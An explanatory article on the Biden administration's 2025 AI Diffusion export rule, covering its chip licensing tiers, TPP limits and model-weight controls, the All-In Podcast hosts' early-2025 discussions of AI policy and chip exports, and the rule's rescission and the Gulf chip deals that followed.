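# The All-In Podcast and the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Rule

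## What was the AI Diffusion rule, and how would it have worked?

The All-In Podcast is a weekly American talk show about technology, markets and politics. Its four hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are investors and entrepreneurs. In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, so from January 2025 Sacks was helping to make the policy that the show discussed.

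The AI Diffusion rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was an American export regulation that the hosts came to criticise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The rule extended the licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. It also put the weights of some AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model, under export control for the first time. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

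### The earlier chip controls

AI developers train and run most of their models on GPUs, a type of chip whose market Nvidia dominates. In October 2022, the United States began requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, including the most powerful GPUs, and certain chipmaking machines to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the purpose as restricting exports that "would advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts".

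In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including the Gulf states. It also began requiring a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought this left two gaps. One was diversion, the movement of controlled chips through smuggling or shell companies to a country that may not buy them. The new rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It gave no estimate of how many chips had been diverted, so it is hard to judge from the rule alone how large the problem was.

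The other gap was that the earlier controls let buyers in uncontrolled countries acquire as many advanced chips as they could pay for. Those controls were based on the view that even a few such chips were dangerous in the hands of certain militaries. BIS had come to believe that a cluster big enough to train a leading AI model was a security concern in itself, because someone could steal the model or misuse the cluster.

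### Who needed a licence, and for how many chips

The rule counted chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre GPU at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. The rule applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also applied to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough. Chips not meant for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, were mostly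 not covered.

BIS required a licence to send anything above those thresholds anywhere in the world. This covered chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan. But most of the rule consisted of ways around the requirement, and these varied by country.

**Close allies.** Companies in 18 places needed no licence. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exception depended on the company's ownership as well as its location, so a data centre in France with a parent company in Abu Dhabi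 could not use it.

BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse export applications for Macau and for countries under arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

**Everyone else.** About 120 countries fell in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. They included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million under ordinary licences over the three years from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval up to that limit and refuse applications beyond it. If a government gave Washington suitable security assurances, its country's limit could rise by up to 100 per cent.

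Dividing 790 million by the H100's 15,824 gives about 49,900 chips. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives a similar figure of roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. Every country in the group had the same limit, so India's was no larger than Malta's. The limit applied to total performance rather than the number of chips, so newer chips would have used it up faster.

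A separate exception for small purchases let any buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or just under 1,700 H100s. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. Purchases by all of a parent company's subsidiaries counted together, so a firm could not raise its limit by setting up new ones. Another exception let private firms receive chips for manufacturing, development or storage, provided they did not train models on them. BIS added it to avoid disrupting the supply chains that assemble servers in countries such as Malaysia and Mexico.

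### Validated end users

Anyone who wanted to build on a larger scale had to become a validated end user, a company BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule created two kinds of validated end user for data centres.

Universal status was open to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. BIS undertook to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, and one approval would cover data centres everywhere except in the embargoed countries. In return the company had to keep most of its computing power close to home:

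- no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the allied group
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, including up to 70,000 in a single country such as the United Arab Emirates. That is more than the Emirates could have imported in three years under ordinary licences. Chips sent to validated end users did not count towards the country limits, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

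National status was open to companies from any country not under embargo, but it covered one country at a time. Each holder had its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Limit per company and country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
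| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS set these figures to keep each national validated end user about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies in the same country could hold the status, so a country whose companies met the conditions could obtain far more than 50,000 chips in total.

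Those conditions required data centres to meet the security standard that US agencies apply to cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. They also needed round-the-clock guards or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response time, and windowless server rooms. Owners had to end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, cut ties with Chinese military bodies, vet their staff and report their chip holdings twice a year.

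### A worked example

A data-centre operator in Poland with no foreign parent that wanted 5,000 H100s, or about 79 million TPP, could buy 1,699 a year without a licence under the exception for small purchases, and would have all 5,000 in the third calendar year. If it could not wait, its supplier could apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would presume approval as long as the order fit within Poland's national limit, but the order would use a tenth of that limit, leaving less for later applicants.

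National validated status would have given the company enough room. But an operator of this size would have had little use for an allowance of 60,000 chips in the spring of 2025, and would still have had to pay for the full set of security measures. It is also unclear whether the company could have obtained the status on its own. One passage of the rule states that BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government first, while another requires an arrangement between the two governments for eligibility.

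The remaining option was to rent computing power from an American cloud company with a data centre in the region. The rule allowed this for running models and for training all but the most advanced ones. This might well have been the easiest choice for a mid-sized firm, and it would have suited the American cloud companies too.

### The control on model weights

The new control on weights applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained using 10²⁶ or more computational operations. BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities but acknowledged that better measures might appear. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

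Open models were exempt, and BIS knew of none at the time that had crossed the threshold. A developer could also train an open model further without making it subject to the controls, as long as the extra training stayed below a set amount. Closed models no more capable than the best open one were exempt as well, since there would be little reason to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer published a stronger open model.

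For models above the threshold, BIS would have denied licences by default for any company from outside the United States and the allied group. Companies from those countries could have sent weights to their own facilities in most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions, such as keeping the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to them. The control would also have applied to foreign developers who trained on American chips. An Emirati company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia hardware, for example, would have needed American permission to send its own weights abroad.

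The rule governed where model weights and large computing clusters were physically located. It did not restrict apps or programming interfaces, so customers could still use the models through them.

### Timetable and reasons

BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public is invited to comment. US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult beforehand. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Comments and compliance were both due by 15 May, and the official record lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The most expensive security conditions for data centres and stored weights had to be met by 15 January 2026.

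BIS based the rule on the risks that advanced models might soon pose. It cited assessments by the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. Spreading the technology in stages would give officials time to understand each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before the weights and the largest clusters went abroad. BIS also accepted that other countries needed chips to benefit from AI and that American firms would have to build overseas to keep their lead, so it included exceptions. It expected modest paperwork, estimating 800 additional submissions.

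BIS's case for the rule depended most on its claim that the licence requirement had to be worldwide. It argued that chips could still be stolen or diverted even when the buyer was approved and in a friendly country, and that it needed to know where chips were going in order to act. This is a reasonable argument for reporting and security conditions, but a weaker one for a fixed limit on the number of chips for each country. BIS defended those limits mainly as a way to reduce diversion and push buyers towards validated status.

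### First reactions

Nvidia objected on the day the rule was released. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Cloud companies were divided. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, had already warned that the plan would shrink the market for American firms and hand customers to Chinese rivals, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expressed confidence that his company could meet the security standards. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, voiced concern in a joint statement. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the exempt list.

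Some analysts were more sympathetic. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND saw the rule as a way to use America's strong position in chips to spread security standards to data centres abroad. Lawyers told clients to prepare. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published ten days after Trump took office, predicted that the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials".

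### The two executive orders

The podcast's hosts also discussed two of Biden's executive orders on AI, and it is easy to confuse these with the export rule.

The first, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, dealt with AI safety in the United States. It required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, and required federal agencies to write standards and guidance on subjects from cybersecurity to discrimination. The main reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the figure that BIS later used for weights, but developers above it did not need a licence. The order did not limit chip sales.

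The second, Executive Order 14141, came out on 14 January 2025, the day after the export rule, and was about building data centres in the United States. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), another law firm's briefing, lists it separately from the rule and describes it as directing federal agencies to lease sites for AI infrastructure. Private developers would pay for construction and supply clean power to match their consumption.

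Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This did not affect the AI Diffusion rule, because BIS had issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not the 2023 order. The rule's May deadline still stood.

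## What did the hosts say about Stargate, Biden's AI policy and chip exports in early 2025?

Between January and May 2025, while the AI Diffusion rule was still official policy, the All-In hosts often discussed AI policy, but mostly other parts of it. They attacked Biden's two executive orders on AI. When they discussed chip exports, they talked about China, and David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya wanted tighter controls. Nobody named the rule in the discussions described below.

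### The week of the rule

BIS released the rule on Monday 13 January. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, released an emergency podcast episode, *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the same day. All-In's next episode, *Red-pilled Billionaires, LA Fire Update, Newsom's Price Caps, TikTok Ban, Jobless MBAs*, came out on 17 January, with the games entrepreneur Mark Pincus as guest and Sacks away. Its chapter list also includes congestion pricing and UFOs. Neither the list nor the accompanying links include anything on chips or exports, although a passing remark would not appear in either.

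### Stargate

Stargate was a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January. OpenAI's partners were the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The export rule did not limit how many chips the data centres could hold, because they would be in the United States.

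Three of the hosts discussed the Stargate plan in the All-In episode *Trump's First Week*, published on 25 January. Their guest was Thomas Laffont, co-founder of the investment firm Coatue Management, who disclosed a stake in OpenAI. By then, Elon Musk and the investor Gavin Baker had written on X that the Stargate partners did not have the money.

Laffont thought Stargate's partners could raise the money if the market for AI was big enough to pay investors back. He argued that they did not need $500 billion in advance, because they could finance one data centre at a time with a mixture of shares and debt. SoftBank could also sell or borrow against its holding in the chip designer Arm. He noted that the largest American technology companies expected to spend $312 billion on capital projects in 2025, so $500 billion over four years was at least the right order of magnitude. His optimism about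 OpenAI came mainly from ChatGPT, which he said had 300 million weekly users and more than 80 per cent of downloads in its market.

Jason Calacanis was less sure about Stargate. He did not know how anyone would earn a return on $500 billion. He used several chatbots every day and found little difference between them, and OpenAI had to compete with Google, Microsoft and Musk. He also doubted that $500 billion was the real number. He suggested that Trump liked big figures and that SoftBank's chief, Masayoshi Son, had obliged by raising an earlier offer of $100 billion. But he thought that even $50 billion or $100 billion would make the country more competitive.

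Palihapitiya questioned whether the spending would buy progress. He said an oil company can work out the cost of a well from the depth of the oil and the hardness of the rock, but in AI the same result might cost a thousandth as much six months later. He called the sum "more of a gimmick than it is a technical commitment". As evidence, he cited a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he said matched OpenAI's o1, could run on a laptop and had cost millions of dollars to train, compared with billions for its American rival. He warned that the president would be embarrassed if Stargate reached its goals with $1 billion and 50 employees.

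Scepticism about the headline figure was reasonable, but DeepSeek was weak evidence against it. The full R1 model was far too large for a laptop, which could run only the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. OpenAI had not published what o1 cost. Data centres run models for customers as well as training them, so cheaper answers can increase total spending if people ask for many more.

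The combined capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon rose to about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, well above the forecast Laffont had quoted for the largest companies. That supports his view that the money was available, but it doesn't settle Calacanis's doubt about whether the investments will pay off.

By September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced Stargate sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and put the investment at more than $400 billion over three years. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running.

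### Electricity and the data-centre order

David Friedberg expected companies to build the data centres with or without the government's help, and argued in the same episode that the real constraint was electricity. He said Americans paid 1.5 to 3 times as much per kilowatt-hour as the Chinese, and that new generating capacity cost much more to build in the United States. He argued that the country would be at a serious disadvantage if economic growth was going to depend on AI, and AI on electricity.

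Some of his figures were wrong. Reading from one of Laffont's slides, he said the United States and China had each been at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2000 and that the United States was now at 1,600 and China at 9,000. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American power plants generated about 3,800 terawatt-hours in 2000 and 4,200 in 2023. China's official totals for those years were about 1,360 and 9,500.

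The slide seems to have shown how much each country's electricity generation had grown since 1985, which Friedberg mistook for total output. American generation grew by about 1,700 terawatt-hours between 1985 and 2023, and Chinese generation by about 9,000, close to the numbers he read out. China produces a little over twice as much electricity as the United States, not almost six times as much. Friedberg was closer a few minutes earlier, when he said that America had about half of China's capacity. His broader point about growth is right, since China added several times as much generation as the United States over that period.

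Laffont said the United States was using export controls to keep its best GPUs from China so that China could not use them against it. But if China one day had ten times as much electricity, he argued, it could make up for weaker chips by running many more of them, and the controls would no longer matter. He wanted the United States to build power stations so that the controls would work, not to repeal them.

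For this to happen, China would also need to make or buy enormous numbers of the weaker chips, and the United States was restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China partly to limit its chip production. Laffont had also told the hosts that American internet companies were spending 20 times as much as Chinese ones on capital projects. He identified a real long-term weakness in the controls, but China's lead in electricity did not show that they were already failing.

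Friedberg and Laffont both favoured nuclear power. Friedberg said that regulation was the only thing holding it back and suggested that the president use emergency powers to remove the obstacles. Palihapitiya was more cautious because, he said, China had spent decades practising how to build reactors quickly and safely and the United States had not.

Earlier in the same conversation, Palihapitiya brought up Biden's data-centre order, which he had also discussed on Tucker Carlson's show. He thought the order began sensibly, by opening federal land to power plants for AI, but went on to "talk about DEI" and require power from certain sources. The second complaint was accurate to the extent that the order had a clean-power requirement.

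Palihapitiya also said that Trump appeared to have overturned the order that day, but Trump didn't revoke it until six months later, on 23 July 2025, in an order on permits for data centres. Palihapitiya may have been thinking of Trump's speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos on the day of the recording, in which Trump promised rapid approval for power plants serving AI and said that companies could use whatever fuel they liked.

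### Sacks on the 2023 AI order

Sacks joined the 23 January recording near the end, straight from the Oval Office. Trump had just signed a new order on AI, and Sacks presented it as the replacement for Biden's 2023 AI order, which he called a "100 page monstrosity of burdensome regulation".

The order was long, though it takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, not 100. Whether it was burdensome is more debatable, since its main requirement for AI developers was to submit reports. Sacks did not say which requirements had held companies back.

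He said the new order made American dominance in AI official policy and directed him, the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office to write an action plan. The plan would set out what the industry needed to lead the world. He added that he was still going through the government's ethics process and could not yet shape policy, so he was mostly listening.

### DeepSeek and the Singapore backdoor

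DeepSeek had become a much bigger story by the episode of 31 January. Nvidia's shares had fallen 17 per cent in a day as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips. Sacks, back on the show, disputed with good reason the idea that the Chinese company had built its model for a few million dollars. The widely quoted figure, about $5.6 million, came from DeepSeek's technical report on an earlier model, V3, and covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said in the report that it had left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. This also undercut the argument Palihapitiya had made about Stargate a week before.

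Palihapitiya now explained DeepSeek's success differently, describing Singapore as a "backdoor" through which China was getting American chips. BIS had designed the AI Diffusion rule partly to prevent such diversion, by requiring licences for large orders from countries such as Singapore. Anyone worried about a Singapore backdoor therefore had a reason to support at least part of the rule.

The episode also aired the opposite concern, that cutting China off would push it to develop its own chips. Tighter controls could help if chips are reaching China through third countries, but could make matters worse if they mainly speed up Chinese manufacturing.

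Sacks had also cited DeepSeek on 27 January, in a post on X defending the decision to repeal the 2023 AI order. The connection is hard to see, since the order had not limited what American companies could train or release. DeepSeek's progress was a reason to take Chinese competition seriously, but not evidence that the order's reporting requirements had slowed American firms.

### Vance's speech in Paris

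Vice-President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, and the hosts discussed his speech in the 15 February episode with their guest, the investor Naval Ravikant. According to the transcript in Speak AI's *JD Vance’s AI Speech, Techno-Optimists vs Doomers, Tariffs, AI Court Cases*, Sacks praised Vance for opening with AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Sacks thought earlier international meetings, European law and "the Biden EO" (the 2023 AI order) had been preoccupied with risk.

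Sacks also liked Vance's message to Europe. Vance said the United States wanted to lead in chips, models and applications and wanted Europeans as partners, but they would have to stop passing rules that fell mainly on American companies. Sacks did not mention here that the AI Diffusion rule left most European Union members off the list of exempt allies, an obvious example of an American regulation that made partnership harder.

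Ravikant agreed that AI needed less regulation, but he was less afraid of AI than of a few people controlling it on everyone else's behalf. He thought leading companies sincerely believed AI was dangerous but also had an interest in believing it, because safety rules could keep competitors out. Friedberg said rich countries were cautious because they had more to lose, while China and India were more excited about what AI could do for their people.

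Vance had also promised in Paris to protect American chips from theft and misuse and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. The administration's support for deregulation therefore did not extend to chip sales to China, as Sacks made clear two months later.

### Nvidia's sales to China

In mid-April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The company expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its computing power to stay within Biden's limits. Sacks defended the new restriction in the All-In episode *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood*, published on 18 April.

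He began by recounting that the first Trump administration had kept the most advanced chipmaking machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, out of China. The Biden administration then restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, and Nvidia responded with a slightly weaker version, the H800. When officials restricted the H800 in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20.

Sacks explained that the problem with the limits was that they mainly covered how many calculations a chip could perform per second. Newer AI models reason at length before they answer, and the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory can matter more for them. The H20 moved this data about 20 per cent faster than the H100, even though the H100 was far more powerful.

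The same criticism applies to the AI Diffusion rule, although Sacks did not make the connection. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which does not include memory. An H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. That is less than a sixth of the H100's TPP and well below the rule's main threshold of 4,800. The H20 also fell short of the alternative test for smaller, denser chips, so a country could have imported any number of H20s without using up its allowance.

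Calacanis presented the case against the restriction, attributing it to Baker and another investor, Bill Gurley. They feared that it would force China to develop its own chips and that America would eventually lose its lead. Sacks asked whether such critics would sell China everything, including a million of Nvidia's latest processors. If not, they accepted export controls in principle and disagreed only about where to set the limit. This is a good reply to anyone who opposes all controls, but it does not show that the H20 should have been restricted.

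Friedberg thought China would build its own chip industry with or without export controls. He said it had begun a $37 billion programme to develop advanced chips, and that Huawei was already selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor. He took the phone as a sign that China might have its own version of ASML's best machines, though the processor's manufacturer had used older equipment. He thought the useful question was whether the controls slowed China down in the meantime. Palihapitiya believed they slowed it down by quite a lot.

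Palihapitiya was much harder on Nvidia. He accused it of working around the rules at every opportunity and claimed that 47 per cent of its revenue came from China and "Chinese related countries". He said a newly formed company in Singapore or Vietnam could place an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Nvidia would fill it without asking where the chips were going. He argued that those countries' AI industries were too small to need so many chips and that "there is only one end market". Palihapitiya had invested in Groq, which makes competing AI chips, and Calacanis hinted at this financial interest when introducing him.

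The 47 per cent figure matches the combined share of Singapore, Taiwan and China in Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025, but Palihapitiya misinterpreted it. The accounts recorded sales by where Nvidia sent the bill. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of revenue on that basis, but Nvidia reported that shipments there came to less than 2 per cent. Many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Taiwan's share reflects the manufacturers there that assemble servers for customers around the world.

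Some chips were diverted, but the revenue figures could not show how many. In February, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Sacks gave another example, saying that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took an order from a company that appeared to have no connection with Huawei and produced around three million chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. He called front companies "a very big problem" and wanted stronger enforcement.

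Palihapitiya wanted the United States, at a minimum, to have some way of knowing where the chips went. The AI Diffusion rule, whose compliance date was less than a month away, would have created one. If a new company in Singapore had ordered $500 million worth of H100s at about $30,000 each, the order would have been for nearly 17,000 chips, ten times what the company could receive in a year without a licence and a third of Singapore's basic three-year allowance. Its supplier would have had to apply to BIS before shipping them. A well-disguised front company might still have got through, but officials would have seen the order and could have asked who was behind it.

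## Why was the rule withdrawn in May 2025, and what took its place?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion rule. In a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and later issue a replacement, but it gave no date for either.

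All three reasons concerned harm the rule would have done. BIS did not answer its own security argument from four months earlier, that someone could steal a leading model from a foreign data centre or pass the centre's chips on to China. It did partly address the second risk in three guidance documents issued the same day.

The first document was about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS thought Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of American export controls, so companies that used them might be breaking the law too. BIS originally said that using them anywhere in the world would violate the controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It had updated the press release by 16 May, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and the later wording mentions only "the risks" of using them. The trade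 law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told its clients that those risks included fines and prison.

The second document warned companies about letting Chinese developers train or run AI models on American chips. The third listed signs that a buyer might be a front, such as a data centre without enough electricity to run the chips it had ordered. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that exporters would have more checking to do. The guidance relied on sellers rather than officials to question buyers, even though a seller loses money if the answers reveal a problem.

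### The rule stayed in the regulations

Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the rule's text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS published the formal rescission in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the May 2025 announcement.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review the announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can vote to overturn it. Commerce argued that it had done no more than begin a longer process and tell the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

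GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but it rejected the rest of the argument. It held in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation was itself a rule, because it removed obligations from every affected company. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". The AI Diffusion rule was therefore still legally in effect in May 2026.

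Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that this made little practical difference, since GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. But Pillsbury, another law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

The withdrawal caused a more serious problem for the October 2023 chip controls, which required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned buyers abroad. The AI Diffusion rule had moved that requirement into the same paragraph as its new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. Exporters asked whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could now buy advanced chips without a licence.

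BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the withdrawal, that it could not. BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, but set no date for a further decision (BIS, 2026). Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Even if the law had no gap, BIS had left exporters unsure for a year about one of the controls aimed most directly at China.

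Exports to the Gulf also still needed licences. In their question to BIS, the exporters assumed that the October 2023 controls still applied to the countries they had covered, including the Gulf states. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the eventual rescission "restores prior license requirements" for the country groups to which the Gulf states belong. Formally, a licence was required whether or not the AI Diffusion rule was in force, because that rule required one for the whole world and the 2023 requirement applied without it. Commerce followed this requirement and issued licences for Gulf projects in the autumn of 2025.

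### The Gulf agreements

Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day BIS made its announcement. During his visit, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, starting with 18,000 of its latest chips. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced that the Emirati company G42 would build a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres.

On All-In, Sacks described two terms of the Gulf agreements. For every dollar a Gulf country invested in data centres at home, it would invest another in the United States, and American companies would run at least 80 per cent of the chips. The White House described the first term slightly differently for the Emirates, saying the country would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the Emirati agreement would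 allow imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. That split matches Sacks's second term, although neither government published the detailed terms.

Both terms resemble conditions that the AI Diffusion rule set for validated end users. The rule favoured American operators by letting them build across most of the world on a single approval. To keep computing power at home, it required American companies to hold at least half of theirs in the United States. The Gulf version had the same goal, but the host country would pay. If the Emirates does fund data centres in the United States as large as its own, the result for those projects would be much the same as under the rule's 50 per cent requirement.

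The negotiators dropped the limits on how much computing power could go to one country. Nvidia's B200, a leading chip in 2025, performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would come to 3.6 billion TPP if they were all B200s. The rule would have allowed a national validated end user 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025 and 4.27 billion by the end of 2026. G42 would have reached 7.2 billion by that later date.

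The rule would also have constrained the American companies. If four of them had shared the other 400,000 chips equally, each would have placed 100,000 in the Emirates. Each would then have needed the equivalent of 1.4 million B200s worldwide after the first year alone to stay within the limit of 7 per cent of its total.

The two governments also promised to protect the chips from diversion, but they negotiated those protections privately. The AI Diffusion rule's security conditions were public and applied to every company that wanted the same status. A private agreement can be stricter than a general rule and better suited to the country, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is. Another government also cannot read it to learn what it would have to do to get the same treatment.

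Deliveries were slower than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's limit was closer to what the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed a single company at that date than to 100,000 chips a year.

### Who brought about the withdrawal?

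Nvidia was the best-known corporate opponent of the rule. Kharon, which researches sanctions and export risks, noted that BIS's reasons for withdrawing it echoed the industry's criticisms. Microsoft's Brad Smith had expected in January to meet the security standards, but by February he argued that limits on countries such as India, Switzerland and Israel would push them towards Chinese suppliers. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule in April and wanted BIS to lower the amount that buyers could import without a licence.

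Seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April to withdraw the rule. Foreign governments had complained about it from the start, and according to Morrison Foerster, the withdrawal came amid protests from industry and American allies.

It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, because they all favoured withdrawal and the administration already disliked Biden's AI policy. The timing is easier to explain, because BIS had to act before 15 May or start enforcing a rule the administration did not want, and Trump was about to offer Gulf governments far more chips than the rule allowed. AP reported that the announcement came "after a week of promises to alter the policy".

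Sacks was well placed to influence the decision. Trump announced Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024. Sacks served part-time as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work a year, and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. In January he said that he could not yet shape policy, but by 13 May he was in Riyadh with Trump, criticising the rule at an investment forum. The New York Times later reported that he had been central to negotiations over chips for the Emirates. He therefore probably favoured the withdrawal and argued for it inside the government, though Kessler gave the order and no public document records what Sacks advised.

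There is no evidence that the podcast itself had any effect. Sacks's influence came from his job at the White House. BIS did not mention the podcast, and none of the lawyers and reporters cited here credits it. In the discussions from January to April described above, the hosts had not attacked the rule by name.

### The replacement that Commerce abandoned

Reuters had reported in April 2025 that officials were considering replacing the country tiers with agreements between governments. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes an entry from BIS's official agenda that spring, in which BIS promised a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. The entry said BIS would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion rule, so the agency apparently meant to keep some of it.

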